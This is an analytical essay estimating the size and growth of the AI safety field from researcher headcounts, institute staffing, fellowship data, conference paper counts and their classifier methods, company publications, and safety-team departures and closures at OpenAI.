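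Counting people directly has other problems. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers who had tagged their Google Scholar profiles "AI governance", and by 2025 there were over 300, which is growth of about 88% a year. But adding a tag takes almost no effort, and some of the 300 may have been doing the same work before the term became popular.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, studied the whole American AI workforce more systematically. It trained a classifier to recognise AI development roles in job advertisements from 2010 to February 2026, then estimated the size of the workforce from a separate set of employee profiles. The same approach could find safety researchers at companies and universities that McAleese never listed. But it would depend on how employers describe jobs, and "safety" in an advertisement can mean anything from alignment research to removing abusive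 comments.

### The 2022 forecast and the apparent slowdown in 2025

McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs in 2025, and he later counted 620, which is 28% more. He reported the error as 22% because he divided the gap by 620 rather than 484. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, a discussion that took place between the two counts, he applied the same growth rate to the whole field and estimated that it had about 580 people. He suspected the true number was much higher, because academic safety research was probably growing faster than the organisations he tracked.

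The forecast was too low, but that doesn't show that growth sped up. In the same model, the number of technical organisations doubles from about 20 to 40 by 2029. McAleese's later list includes about 40 that already existed in 2022, so the field had already reached the 2029 figure when he made the forecast. Much of the apparent growth since then consists of groups that he found later.

One reader noticed that McAleese kept revising the counts for earlier years upward, and inferred from the size of those revisions that the field might be 50% to 100% larger than the latest count, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. The inference is too strong, because some of the upward revision came from assuming that organisations never grow, and that part is not evidence that the latest count misses people.

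Another reader thought the curves were levelling off in 2025. McAleese replied that it was only September, so organisations founded later in the year weren't in the data. His list has 10 technical organisations founded in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 5 in 2025. At that rate the full year would have about 7, less than half the 2024 number, so the missing months can't explain the whole drop. Very new groups are also hard to find, since many have no website or publications yet. The reconstruction also leaves out growth at existing organisations, so a year in which they hired heavily but few new ones appeared would look flat. The levelling off is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown.

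Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Growth of 21% to 40% would raise the 2025 total to between about 1,330 and 1,540, but this extrapolates from a doubtful base and can't show whether the surge in funding has led to more hiring.

### Staff at government institutes

Staff estimates for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) vary widely, although government bodies should be easier to count because they answer to legislatures and publish some staffing figures. In early 2025 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, credited AISI with over 150 staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives roughly 100 employees. AISI claims more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, while another page of its website still lists "over 30 technical staff".

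The newspaper may have mistaken the technical staff for the whole institute. The figure of 30 is almost certainly out of date, and an analyst who relied on that page would have missed most of the institute's growth. McAleese listed 50 technical and 25 governance FTEs at AISI. The institute now reports twice as many technical staff, and some of the difference may come from hiring since September 2025.

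Staff counts for the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law, form a clearer series. Voss counted about 85 staff in early 2025, only about 30 of whom were working on the law. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* later reported more than 125, with plans to recruit 35 more by the end of 2025. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported an official total of more than 140 in 2026, so the office seems to have missed its target.

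Only part of this growth belongs to the AI safety field, since just over 40 of the 140 people work in the AI safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined figure of 71 for that unit and the regulation and compliance unit, with about 40 more posts expected across the two during 2027. McAleese's figure of 50 FTEs for the office is reasonable if only the AI safety unit is counted. Using the full 140 instead would add 90 people to the field's total without any new hiring.

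The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is much smaller than AISI, which has more than three times its staff and almost six times its funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI's budget has stayed at $10 million for three years, which leaves little room for new posts (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The careers page that its parent agency, NIST, updated on 30 September listed at least two teams as not hiring (NIST, 2026).

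Institutes also struggle to fill their posts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a congressional hearing that experts in testing models could easily earn more in the private sector. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes Britain's rigid promotion rules and slow security clearances, the latter of which can keep experts who have not lived in the UK for long out of classified discussions. Institute headcount may therefore lag well behind a government's interest in AI safety.

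### Safety teams at AI companies

The leading AI companies don't publish the size of their safety teams using a common definition. McAleese inferred his figures from the companies' research agendas and publications, and tried to include only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

| Company | Technical safety FTEs, 2022 | Technical safety FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | 40 |
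| Google DeepMind | 20 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 15 |
| Meta | – | 5 |

These estimates are too rough to show which companies expanded. McAleese's range for OpenAI in 2022 was 5 to 50, so the estimated fall from 20 to 15 could easily be an error. One reader thought Google DeepMind's team had passed 40.

A claim by MATS suggests that the 2025 figures are too low. In a call for applicants, MATS reported that over 200 of its alumni were working on safety or security at a list of employers that included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, AISI, Redwood, METR and Apollo. McAleese's technical figures for those seven add up to 195. If both numbers were right, MATS alumni alone would outnumber everyone doing technical safety work at these employers. The comparison isn't exact, because the MATS list also includes RAND and ends with "and more", and some of the alumni do policy work. But plenty of safety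 researchers never attended MATS, so McAleese probably missed many people at these places.

Even a much higher figure would be small beside the companies' total staff. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026), Olson gave a rough estimate that the people making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The count depends on who qualifies as a safety worker. Some definitions include an engineer who builds filters to block requests for help with weapons, but McAleese's does not. Until companies report their teams by function, outsiders can't tell whether a safety team has grown or the job title has been applied more broadly.

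### Training programmes

Training programmes keep better records than most employers. MATS, which pairs trainees with experienced researchers for 10 to 12 weeks, had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes about 120 at a time. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of its selection data, covers the summer 2026 cohort:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
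|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Demand for places at MATS has grown faster than supply. Longterm Wiki, a weak source because it is machine-written, lists 461 applicants for 60 places in summer 2023. If that is right, applications rose almost fivefold in three years while places per cohort doubled. Cohort size also understates the recent expansion, because MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026.

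Totals like these are easy to inflate. MATS applicants can choose several research tracks, so adding up the applications to each track gives 3,465 from only 2,203 people. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships and found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. Adding up the graduates of every programme would count these people more than once.

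Fellows are also awkward to convert into FTEs. Three MATS cohorts of 120 people produce 360 graduates a year, but each works for only 10 to 12 weeks, so together they amount to about 70 to 85 FTEs. Counting each fellow as a full-time researcher would overstate their total work time more than fourfold.

Most MATS graduates appear to stay in the field. In 2026 MATS reported 527 alumni, and said 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. MATS now gives a figure of 75% on its website for those who finished before 2026. The newer figure includes people who have had less time to find a job, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean placement is getting worse.

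These figures come from the programme itself. Only 123 alumni answered its 2025 survey, and MATS warns that the results are biased because successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. The LinkedIn study also found roughly 80% across the nine fellowships, but its author worked quickly, used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye whether each job counted as AI safety. He estimated that a further 4.5% had gone to leading AI companies in roles outside the safety teams, where they may be adding to the industry whose risks the programmes were meant to reduce.

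### Applicants and funded jobs

Training places are temporary, and the number of people who want to work on AI safety differs from the number who can get paid to do it. Research fellowship programmes expected to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. If the field grew by 40% from McAleese's figure of 1,100, it would add about 440 jobs, enough for roughly one in five of those graduates. Replacing people who leave would create more openings, and some fellows will return to a degree or take another fellowship.

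This is hard to reconcile with placement rates of 75% to 80%. MATS is one of the most selective programmes, so its graduates may do much better than average. "Working in AI safety" could also include people on short grants, whom a count of organisations would miss. McAleese's total may also be far too low. All three explanations are probably partly true, and a survey that followed one year's graduates for two years would show which matters most.

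Rejections are poor evidence about the quality of applicants. *B1* explains that MATS used its second stage to cut the pool to a size that mentors could review, so many of the 1,187 people who dropped out at that stage may have been good enough. At the last stage, 63 people whom mentors had ranked went onto the waiting list. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, says that fellowships, courses and projects have far more applicants than places. A rise in applications shows that more people are interested, but the field's capacity grows only if someone pays for more places and jobs.

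Employers can be short of staff even when many people apply for jobs. Hiring managers have said they look for researchers who can work without much supervision, because they have too few senior people to manage beginners. Fellowships mostly produce beginners. Senior operations staff, who run an organisation's hiring and finances, are also scarce, and few programmes train them. Advertisements for these jobs can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the requirements. An organisation may therefore have enough money for ten more researchers but be unable to expand until it finds an experienced manager.

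## Publications

Papers are the easiest output of AI safety research to count, because most are public and list a date and authors. Deciding which papers are about safety is much harder. Three large counts are based on different definitions of a safety paper, and anyone could quote them selectively to make safety look like a small, stagnant part of AI research or one of its fastest-growing parts.

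The broadest count comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which searches a large collection of journal articles, conference papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports the results for 2018 to 2023. A second count, made in 2026, covers three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The third, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), covers ten conferences: those three, one on AI in general, three on language processing and three on ethics and society.

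| | ETO | Three-conference count | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers searched | English-language AI research of all kinds | 55,794 accepted papers | 69,290 accepted papers |
| What counts as safety | Making AI systems work as intended with few side effects | Risks from advanced and misaligned systems | Misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk |
| Classifier | A model trained on articles that staff had labelled | A DeepSeek language model | Two DeepSeek language models |
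| Safety papers found | About 45,000 | 2,328 | 2,182 |
| Growth | 312%, 2018–2023 | From 9 to 999, 2019–2026 | From 34 to 1,282, 2020–2025 |
| Safety's share | About 2% | From 0.3% to 8.3% | From 0.5% to 6.4% |

### Why one share looks flat

The definitions explain part of the difference. ETO includes research on making image classifiers work on blurred pictures, which was common long before chatbots. The conference counts cover work on problems such as misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Few conference papers dealt with those problems in 2019. A hundredfold increase in seven years is possible for a category that starts with nine papers, but not for one that already has thousands a year.

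Where papers are published also matters. About 10% of the AI articles in ETO's collection apply AI to medicine, and a team training a model to read X-rays has little reason to write about misalignment. People who develop general-purpose models are much more likely to publish at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

The choice of years probably matters most, because ETO's series stops just before the conference shares jumped:

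| Year | Three-conference count | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | – |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 (8.3%) | – |

In 2023 the conference shares were lower than ETO's 2%. They rose steeply a year later, when much of the research begun after the release of ChatGPT would have reached the conferences. The rise also came after March 2023, when Cowen thought the safety movement had peaked.

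Safety's share of AI research may not be flat in ETO's data. ETO published one rounded figure, and a share that rose from 1.6% to 2.4% would round to 2% throughout. Its newer data, for 2019 to 2024, imply about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts AI research in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly a tenth of all AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety's share would then be a little under 3%. But ETO revised its data between the two editions, so some of that rise may come from a change of method.

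*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* found that five leading conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so safety papers there had to increase about tenfold to keep the same share. In the three-conference count, safety's share nearly tripled in 2024, then grew by 46% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. Although this relative growth slowed, the yearly gains in percentage points were fairly steady at 2.6, 1.9 and 2.3.

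The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML because NeurIPS had not yet taken place, so the number of papers will rise. The share of papers that are about safety may not change much, since it has been similar at all three conferences so far.

### Safety, ethics and reliability

Safety shares a border with two other kinds of research. One is AI ethics, whose subjects include discrimination and privacy. The other is reliability research, which aims to make systems accurate, robust and explainable, whether or not a failure would be dangerous. The published rules of two of the counts put the same paper in different places:

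| Invented example of a paper | ETO | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Making an image classifier work on blurred pictures | Safety | Reliability |
| Reducing stereotypes in a chatbot's answers | Safety | Ethics |
| Explaining how a small language model stores facts | Safety | Safety |
| Proposing licences for developers of advanced AI | Probably not safety | Safety |
| Training a model without exposing private data | Usually not safety | Ethics |

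Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) treats safety, security, robustness, fairness and privacy as separate dimensions of "responsible AI". A count of responsible AI papers would include all five, so it couldn't be used as a count of safety papers.

Two studies can find similar shares of safety papers but count different papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and classed 2,874 (2.8%) as purely about safety, close to the 3.1% that Silva and Oduro found. But when Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 of those safety papers in their own data, they found that their first screen had put only 27% under safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and the rest under ethics. The shares are similar largely by coincidence, since the studies used different definitions,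 venues and years. The two studies agreed much better about ethics, where the overlap was 81%.

Silva and Oduro also report that safety overtook ethics in 2025, by 1,282 papers to 1,213. That result depends on how papers are classified. Reclassifying 35 safety papers as ethics would reverse it, and their ethics category includes 949 papers on privacy over the six years, which another analyst might count separately. Without the three ethics conferences, safety's lead is much wider, at 1,255 to 836.

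Counting AI ethics as part of the safety field would change the growth rate far more, because the combined field is larger but has grown more slowly. Safety and ethics papers together rose from 352 in 2020 to 2,495 in 2025, a sevenfold increase, while safety papers alone rose 38-fold. The combined share of accepted papers rose from 5.1% to 12.4%.

The case for keeping AI safety and AI ethics separate is that their researchers mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller examined who wrote papers together and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. They regard this separation as a weakness because both fields study similar problems under different names. For example, safety researchers ask how people can supervise a very capable system, while ethics researchers ask who is accountable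 for a system's decisions.

Silva and Oduro make a sharper objection to the boundary, arguing that racism against Black people is itself catastrophic and that a field which files it under ethics has decided whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. Of the 2,182 safety papers they found, 8 mention race in the abstract and none mentions Black communities. This is partly because their own rules normally classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics. They acknowledge this, and also checked the wording of abstracts in every category. Only 3 of 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. That is good evidence of how researchers label racial harm. Whether they should call it a safety problem is a moral question, and the answer affects how large the field is.

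### Growth by country

ETO's newer data show safety research growing much faster in China than in the United States:

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% |

The American figure equals about 11% a year and the Chinese figure about 36%. The same gap appears in other areas of AI. In research on autonomy, which includes self-driving cars, Chinese output grew by 268% over the same years and American output by 28%. The difference in safety research therefore probably reflects the general expansion of Chinese science more than a new Chinese interest in safety. ETO's earlier edition found that Chinese institutions had a smaller presence in safety than in AI research overall.

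The United States still leads among the most cited tenth of safety articles, with 30% compared with China's 16%. India has grown from a very low base, but its articles average 13 citations each, compared with 48 for American articles.

American safety research has not shrunk, although the newer edition includes fewer articles with American authors than the earlier one. The earlier edition had roughly 13,500 (30% of about 45,000). The newer one has 11,829, even though it drops 2018 and adds 2024, a year with more American articles than 2019. The fall is most likely due to ETO improving its records of authors' employers between the editions. Growth rates within one edition are safer to use.

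The Chinese figures carry an extra uncertainty. ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, according to its *Documentation*, so research that appears only in Chinese is missing. If Chinese safety researchers have switched to publishing in English, some of the 365% growth reflects that switch. ETO warns against using publication counts alone to judge which country is ahead.

### How a language model sorts the papers

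Both conference studies used a language model to categorize each paper from its title and abstract, following written definitions. They used a model because reading 69,290 papers is impractical and keyword searches work badly. For example, "alignment" can mean matching a system to human values or lining up two images, and "bias" can be social or statistical.

Silva and Oduro filtered papers in two stages. In the first, a model put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. They told the model to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, because the second stage could remove papers kept by mistake but could not recover discarded ones. The first stage kept 3,172 safety papers and 5,202 ethics papers.

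A second model, given a prompt of about 4,100 words, then scored the same abstracts on how central the concern was to each paper. A score of 1 meant a side note, 2 meant a goal equal to the others and 3 meant the main goal. Dropping those that scored 1 left 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

To check the results, they ran a sample through Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 98% of the first-stage decisions to keep or drop a paper, and on 85% of the centrality test decisions. The 85% is weaker evidence than it seems, because two raters who each approve nearly everything will agree on most papers even if neither pays attention.

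Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this. It compares the agreement two raters reached with the agreement they would have reached by giving out their labels at random in the same proportions:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The centrality test scored 0.46, usually described as moderate. With observed agreement of 85%, that score implies chance agreement of about 72%, since (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) = 0.46. Chance agreement is high because both models passed most of the papers. The DeepSeek model passed 77%, and the published figures imply that Gemma passed about 92%.

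Kappa falls sharply when one label dominates, as it does here, so Silva and Oduro also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.79. One of them read the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed about centrality, and agreed with the DeepSeek model on 29. This offers only limited reassurance, because the reader had helped design the study and nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed but might both have been wrong.

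Using Gemma for the centrality test would have left roughly a fifth more papers in the two fields combined, and this would have had little effect on the trend. An error of that size matters when comparing safety with ethics in 2025, but it could not produce a 38-fold rise unless the errors had also changed drastically from year to year.

The close match between the two conference counts provides limited confirmation because both used DeepSeek models and four almost identical categories. They also largely cover the same papers, since ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply 59% of those in Silva and Oduro's study. The check with Gemma is more useful because a different model gave a similar result. Gemma would have kept 12.5% of all papers at the first stage, compared with DeepSeek's 12.1%. A separate survey of AI literature, *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database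 and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), found the steepest growth in safety and robustness, which it grouped together.

ETO's classifier, by contrast, is a statistical model that staff developed using 2,806 articles they had labelled by hand, according to ETO's *Documentation*. Other researchers relabelled 256 of the articles and agreed with the first label in 75% of cases. A model trained on labels that people disagree about this often can't be very precise.

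In tests, ETO's model flagged 80% of the safety articles in the sample, and staff judged that 73% of the articles it flagged were about safety. The missed articles and the false positives partly cancel out in a total. However, staff had drawn some of the sample from conferences and workshops relevant to safety. Safety articles are much rarer in AI research overall, so a higher proportion of the articles flagged there may be mistakes.

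All these methods rely on how authors describe their work. If "safety" became a fashionable word after 2023, some researchers would have added it to the abstracts of papers they would have written anyway, and a model given only the abstracts could count those papers as new safety research. Safetywashing by companies would have the same effect. Reading a sample of full papers from 2022 and 2025 would show how much of the change was in the wording and how much was in the research. Silva and Oduro plan to recode some papers from their full texts.

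### What the papers study

Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find out how it can be made to misbehave) and alignment training make up 72% of the conference papers on safety in Silva and Oduro's study. Four topics closely tied to the most extreme risks are rare: control (limiting the damage from a model that may be working against its developers), scheming (a model hiding its aims), tests for dangerous capabilities, and biorisk.

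| Topic | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | Three-conference count, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 657 |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 286 |
| Alignment training | 398 | 457 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 55 |
| Control | 2 | 9 |
| Biorisk | 1 | 3 |
| All safety papers | 2,182 | 2,328 |

The last four topics account for 28 papers (1.3% of the total) in one study and 101 (4.3%) in the other. The counts probably differ because the studies categorize papers differently and only one includes 2026. In both studies, papers mainly about these topics account for only a small part of the growth.

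Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophic risks used to argue publicly for the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. Their rules for counting papers give this some support, since they count interpretability as safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even toy models. A researcher could write such a paper purely out of curiosity. More than a third of the safety abstracts don't describe any harm.

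Some of the other 2,154 papers may also help prevent catastrophe, because papers are categorised by subject and the same method can reduce both minor and grave risks. Interpretability could one day reveal a model's hidden aims, and the techniques that stop a chatbot from insulting people may also stop it from explaining how to culture a virus. The people who compiled the three-conference count considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), but found that language models judged this poorly and that human judgements could conflict.

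Conferences are also a poor place to look for some of this research. Companies publish tests for dangerous capabilities in the reports that accompany new models, and may keep the details of biological tests secret. Silva and Oduro also excluded the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers might well submit a new test. Their count of 28 papers is fair for the main tracks, but it probably seriously understates the total amount of research.

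The mix of topics has changed as the field has grown. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while research on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Silva and Oduro describe it as having almost disappeared, but the number of papers hardly changed, from 6 of 34 to about 8 of 1,282.

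The shares for 2020 are unreliable because they are based on so few papers. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model, was the largest topic between 2020 and 2022, ahead of interpretability. Silva and Oduro count robustness work on narrow image classifiers as reliability research, which may explain the disagreement.

The growth in papers is strong evidence that more machine learning researchers are studying how to understand and restrain advanced models. It is much weaker evidence that work on the most serious risks has grown at the same rate. A reader who cares mainly about scheming or biological weapons should follow those topics separately. In the three-conference count, papers on dangerous-capability tests, scheming and monitoring all increased from essentially none, but there are still too few to estimate a reliable growth rate.

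### Who writes the papers

The three-conference count also recorded which papers had links to AI safety organisations, training programmes or funders. Its compilers searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for a list of names, then used a language model to check the matches. They found links in 5 of 9 papers in 2019 and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could get.

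The first of these shares is much less informative than the later figures, because one more paper would have moved it by 11 percentage points. Output from the tracked organisations rose 30-fold, and the number of papers without a visible link to them rose from 4 to 804. Most of the growth therefore came from outside the organisations that counts of the field usually include. This supports the objection that McAleese's headcount misses many researchers who work elsewhere.

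A falling share of publications from the founding organisations could be a sign of success, because it may mean that ordinary computer science has absorbed AI safety. Many fields begin with a small circle of founders and later become part of the normal curriculum. A professor who has never applied for a safety grant may now supervise a student working on red-teaming, and on this reading the subject no longer depends on a few charitable donors.

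The other reading is dilution. Newcomers may choose the parts of safety that fit an existing research career, such as devising an attack on a chatbot and reporting its success rate. Their papers would raise the total but do little about the problems that worried the field's founders. The shift towards attacking and constraining chatbots fits this reading, but it also fits the absorption reading, because far more people now use chatbots and they need testing.

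An analyst could already distinguish between these readings, because the compilers published each paper's topic along with their results on organisations. If papers on scheming and control come mainly from the tracked groups, the newcomers have expanded the field without joining its most safety-specific work. If the newcomers and the tracked groups write about similar topics, dilution is less likely, although comparing topics doesn't measure the quality of the papers.

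Gaps in the list could also explain some of the apparent decline. A new safety group missing from the list counts as an outsider, and so does a professor whose grant the compilers overlooked. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of links to organisations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only from about 16% to 17%, so it would take a much larger error to account for the whole decline.

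The ranking of organisations depends on how co-authored papers are credited. If each paper is credited only to the organisation that led the work, MATS comes first with 48 papers and Google DeepMind has 42. If a paper is credited to every organisation with an affiliated author, DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The papers also reflect the concentration in funding. Among charitable funders, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers and the next largest, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10.

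### What AI companies publish

A company's publications are one of the few public signs of how it divides its research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied work on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They found 383 papers on safety and reliability from the companies and 795 from the universities. These make up 15% to 18% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% to 13% of the universities'. (The paper's totals don't make clear whether the figures for all papers already include the safety ones.)

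These shares are much higher than those at the conferences because the definition of safety is broader and the comparison covers only generative AI. The companies' safety papers increasingly dealt with alignment and with testing before release. Only 4% of their papers covered high-risk areas such as medicine, finance and misinformation. An earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024), found similar gaps. It sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine approaches, and noted two others that outside researchers were exploring but none of the papers covered.

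Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looked for changes over time at the same three companies. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, and had a Gemini model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. He fitted a curve to safety's share of each company's publications. The share had fallen steadily at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at DeepMind. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dated mostly from 2023.

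Finke called his method an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know. A blog post can represent a week's work or a year's, and the companies have different standards for what they post. The uncertainty ranges around the three curves also overlapped or nearly did.

Readers pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate website that Finke had not searched, so he had undercounted its safety work. He agreed and said he would probably need to produce a second version. If Anthropic moved its alignment posts to that site over time, that could explain much of the apparent decline.

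A more basic objection is that AI companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models. Suppose a company has 100 safety projects and 900 projects to improve its models, and publishes half of the safety projects and a tenth of the others. Safety would make up 36% of its publications but only 10% of its research. If the company then became more secretive about its models, safety's share of publications would rise even if its priorities stayed the same. Finke expected successful results to be published after about six months, but another reader replied that companies seldom release them at all. If that reader is right, the publication share mainly measures what companies are willing to make public.

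### What conference counts leave out

A large part of AI safety research never reaches the main track of a conference. It appears instead in workshops, preprints, institute reports and blog posts, which the two conference counts exclude. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and evaluators such as METR may release important results as reports. A policy institute could produce influential work for years without adding a paper to either count.

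These gaps make the totals too low, but they can also exaggerate the growth. If researchers who used to post their results on internet forums now submit them to conferences, the count rises even if they do no more research than before. Someone could test this by recording everything a fixed group of safety researchers published each year, wherever it appeared.

Counts of conference papers also depend on reviewers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, so most submitted work doesn't appear in that year's count. Reviewers who once regarded safety as speculative may have become more sympathetic after 2023. If so, safety's share of accepted papers would have risen faster than its share of papers written, and a count of submissions would show slower growth.

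## Staff departures and closed teams

Staff departures are the most visible evidence about the state of the AI safety field, but they are easy to misread because news reports describe five different events in similar terms. An employee may leave for ordinary reasons such as better pay, resign in protest, be dismissed, move to another safety employer, or be reassigned when the company closes their team.

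| Event | Effect on the size of the field | Effect on safety's influence inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary turnover | Down by one until someone fills the post, unless the person stays in the field | Small, unless the person was senior |
| Resignation in protest | Depends on the person's old job and next one | One critic fewer inside, but managers may face more pressure |
| Dismissal | Depends on the person's next job | Probably down, if colleagues become more cautious |
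| Team closed, staff reassigned | None at first, if they continue the same work | Down if the team had its own budget and a senior leader |
| Move to another safety employer | None | Down at the old employer, up at the new one |

One person can belong in two rows. Jan Leike, for example, jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. He resigned in protest in May 2024 and then joined Anthropic, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who wanted to concentrate on safety, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI lost two senior advocates of safety work, but both stayed in the field.

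### OpenAI and Oxford in 2024

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had left OpenAI by May 2024. Leike and Ilya Sutskever had co-led the Superalignment team, where William Saunders was a researcher. Ryan Lowe had worked on alignment, Daniel Kokotajlo on governance and Cullen O'Keefe on policy. OpenAI had dismissed the other two, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov.

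Leike complained that his team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. If he was right, the team had lost influence inside the company well before he resigned, and his departure was a lagging indicator of that loss, even if the public first heard of the problem that week.

OpenAI closed Superalignment within days and described the change as integrating the group more deeply across its research. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some of the remaining members moved to teams where they could do similar work. The closure itself may therefore have removed few researchers from that work, but it eliminated the one team with a public claim to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

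A month earlier, Oxford University had closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and which did some of the earliest academic work on risks from advanced AI. The institute blamed friction with the university's philosophy faculty, which had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. The closure is therefore better evidence about one institute's relations with its university than about demand for the research. McAleese's list has 15 technical safety organisations founded in the same year as the two closures, although anyone who saw both closures that spring could reasonably have thought the field was collapsing.

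### Later closures at OpenAI

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, whose leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work.) OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*, called this the second time OpenAI had disbanded a core safety unit. That count leaves out AGI Readiness, so even a list of closures needs a rule for which teams qualify.

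OpenAI called the closure of its Mission Alignment team a routine reorganisation. Six or seven people moved to other teams, and Joshua Achiam, who had led it, became the company's chief futurist. By August he had left OpenAI. Reassignment can lead to departure, so an analyst should check where the staff of a closed team are working six months or a year later.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, also left that summer. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to put one executive in charge of both research and safety. This could strengthen safety work by giving its manager authority over the people who build the models, or weaken it because the same manager has to deliver those models.

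A month later, news outlets reported that OpenAI had also closed its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, relayed the Financial Times story on 17 August. OpenAI denied the report, and Constantin (2026) added the denial to her article, *OpenAI preparedness team*. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) has a new headline, but its picture caption still announces the shutdown. A list of closed teams compiled on the first day and never updated would show the closure as undisputed.

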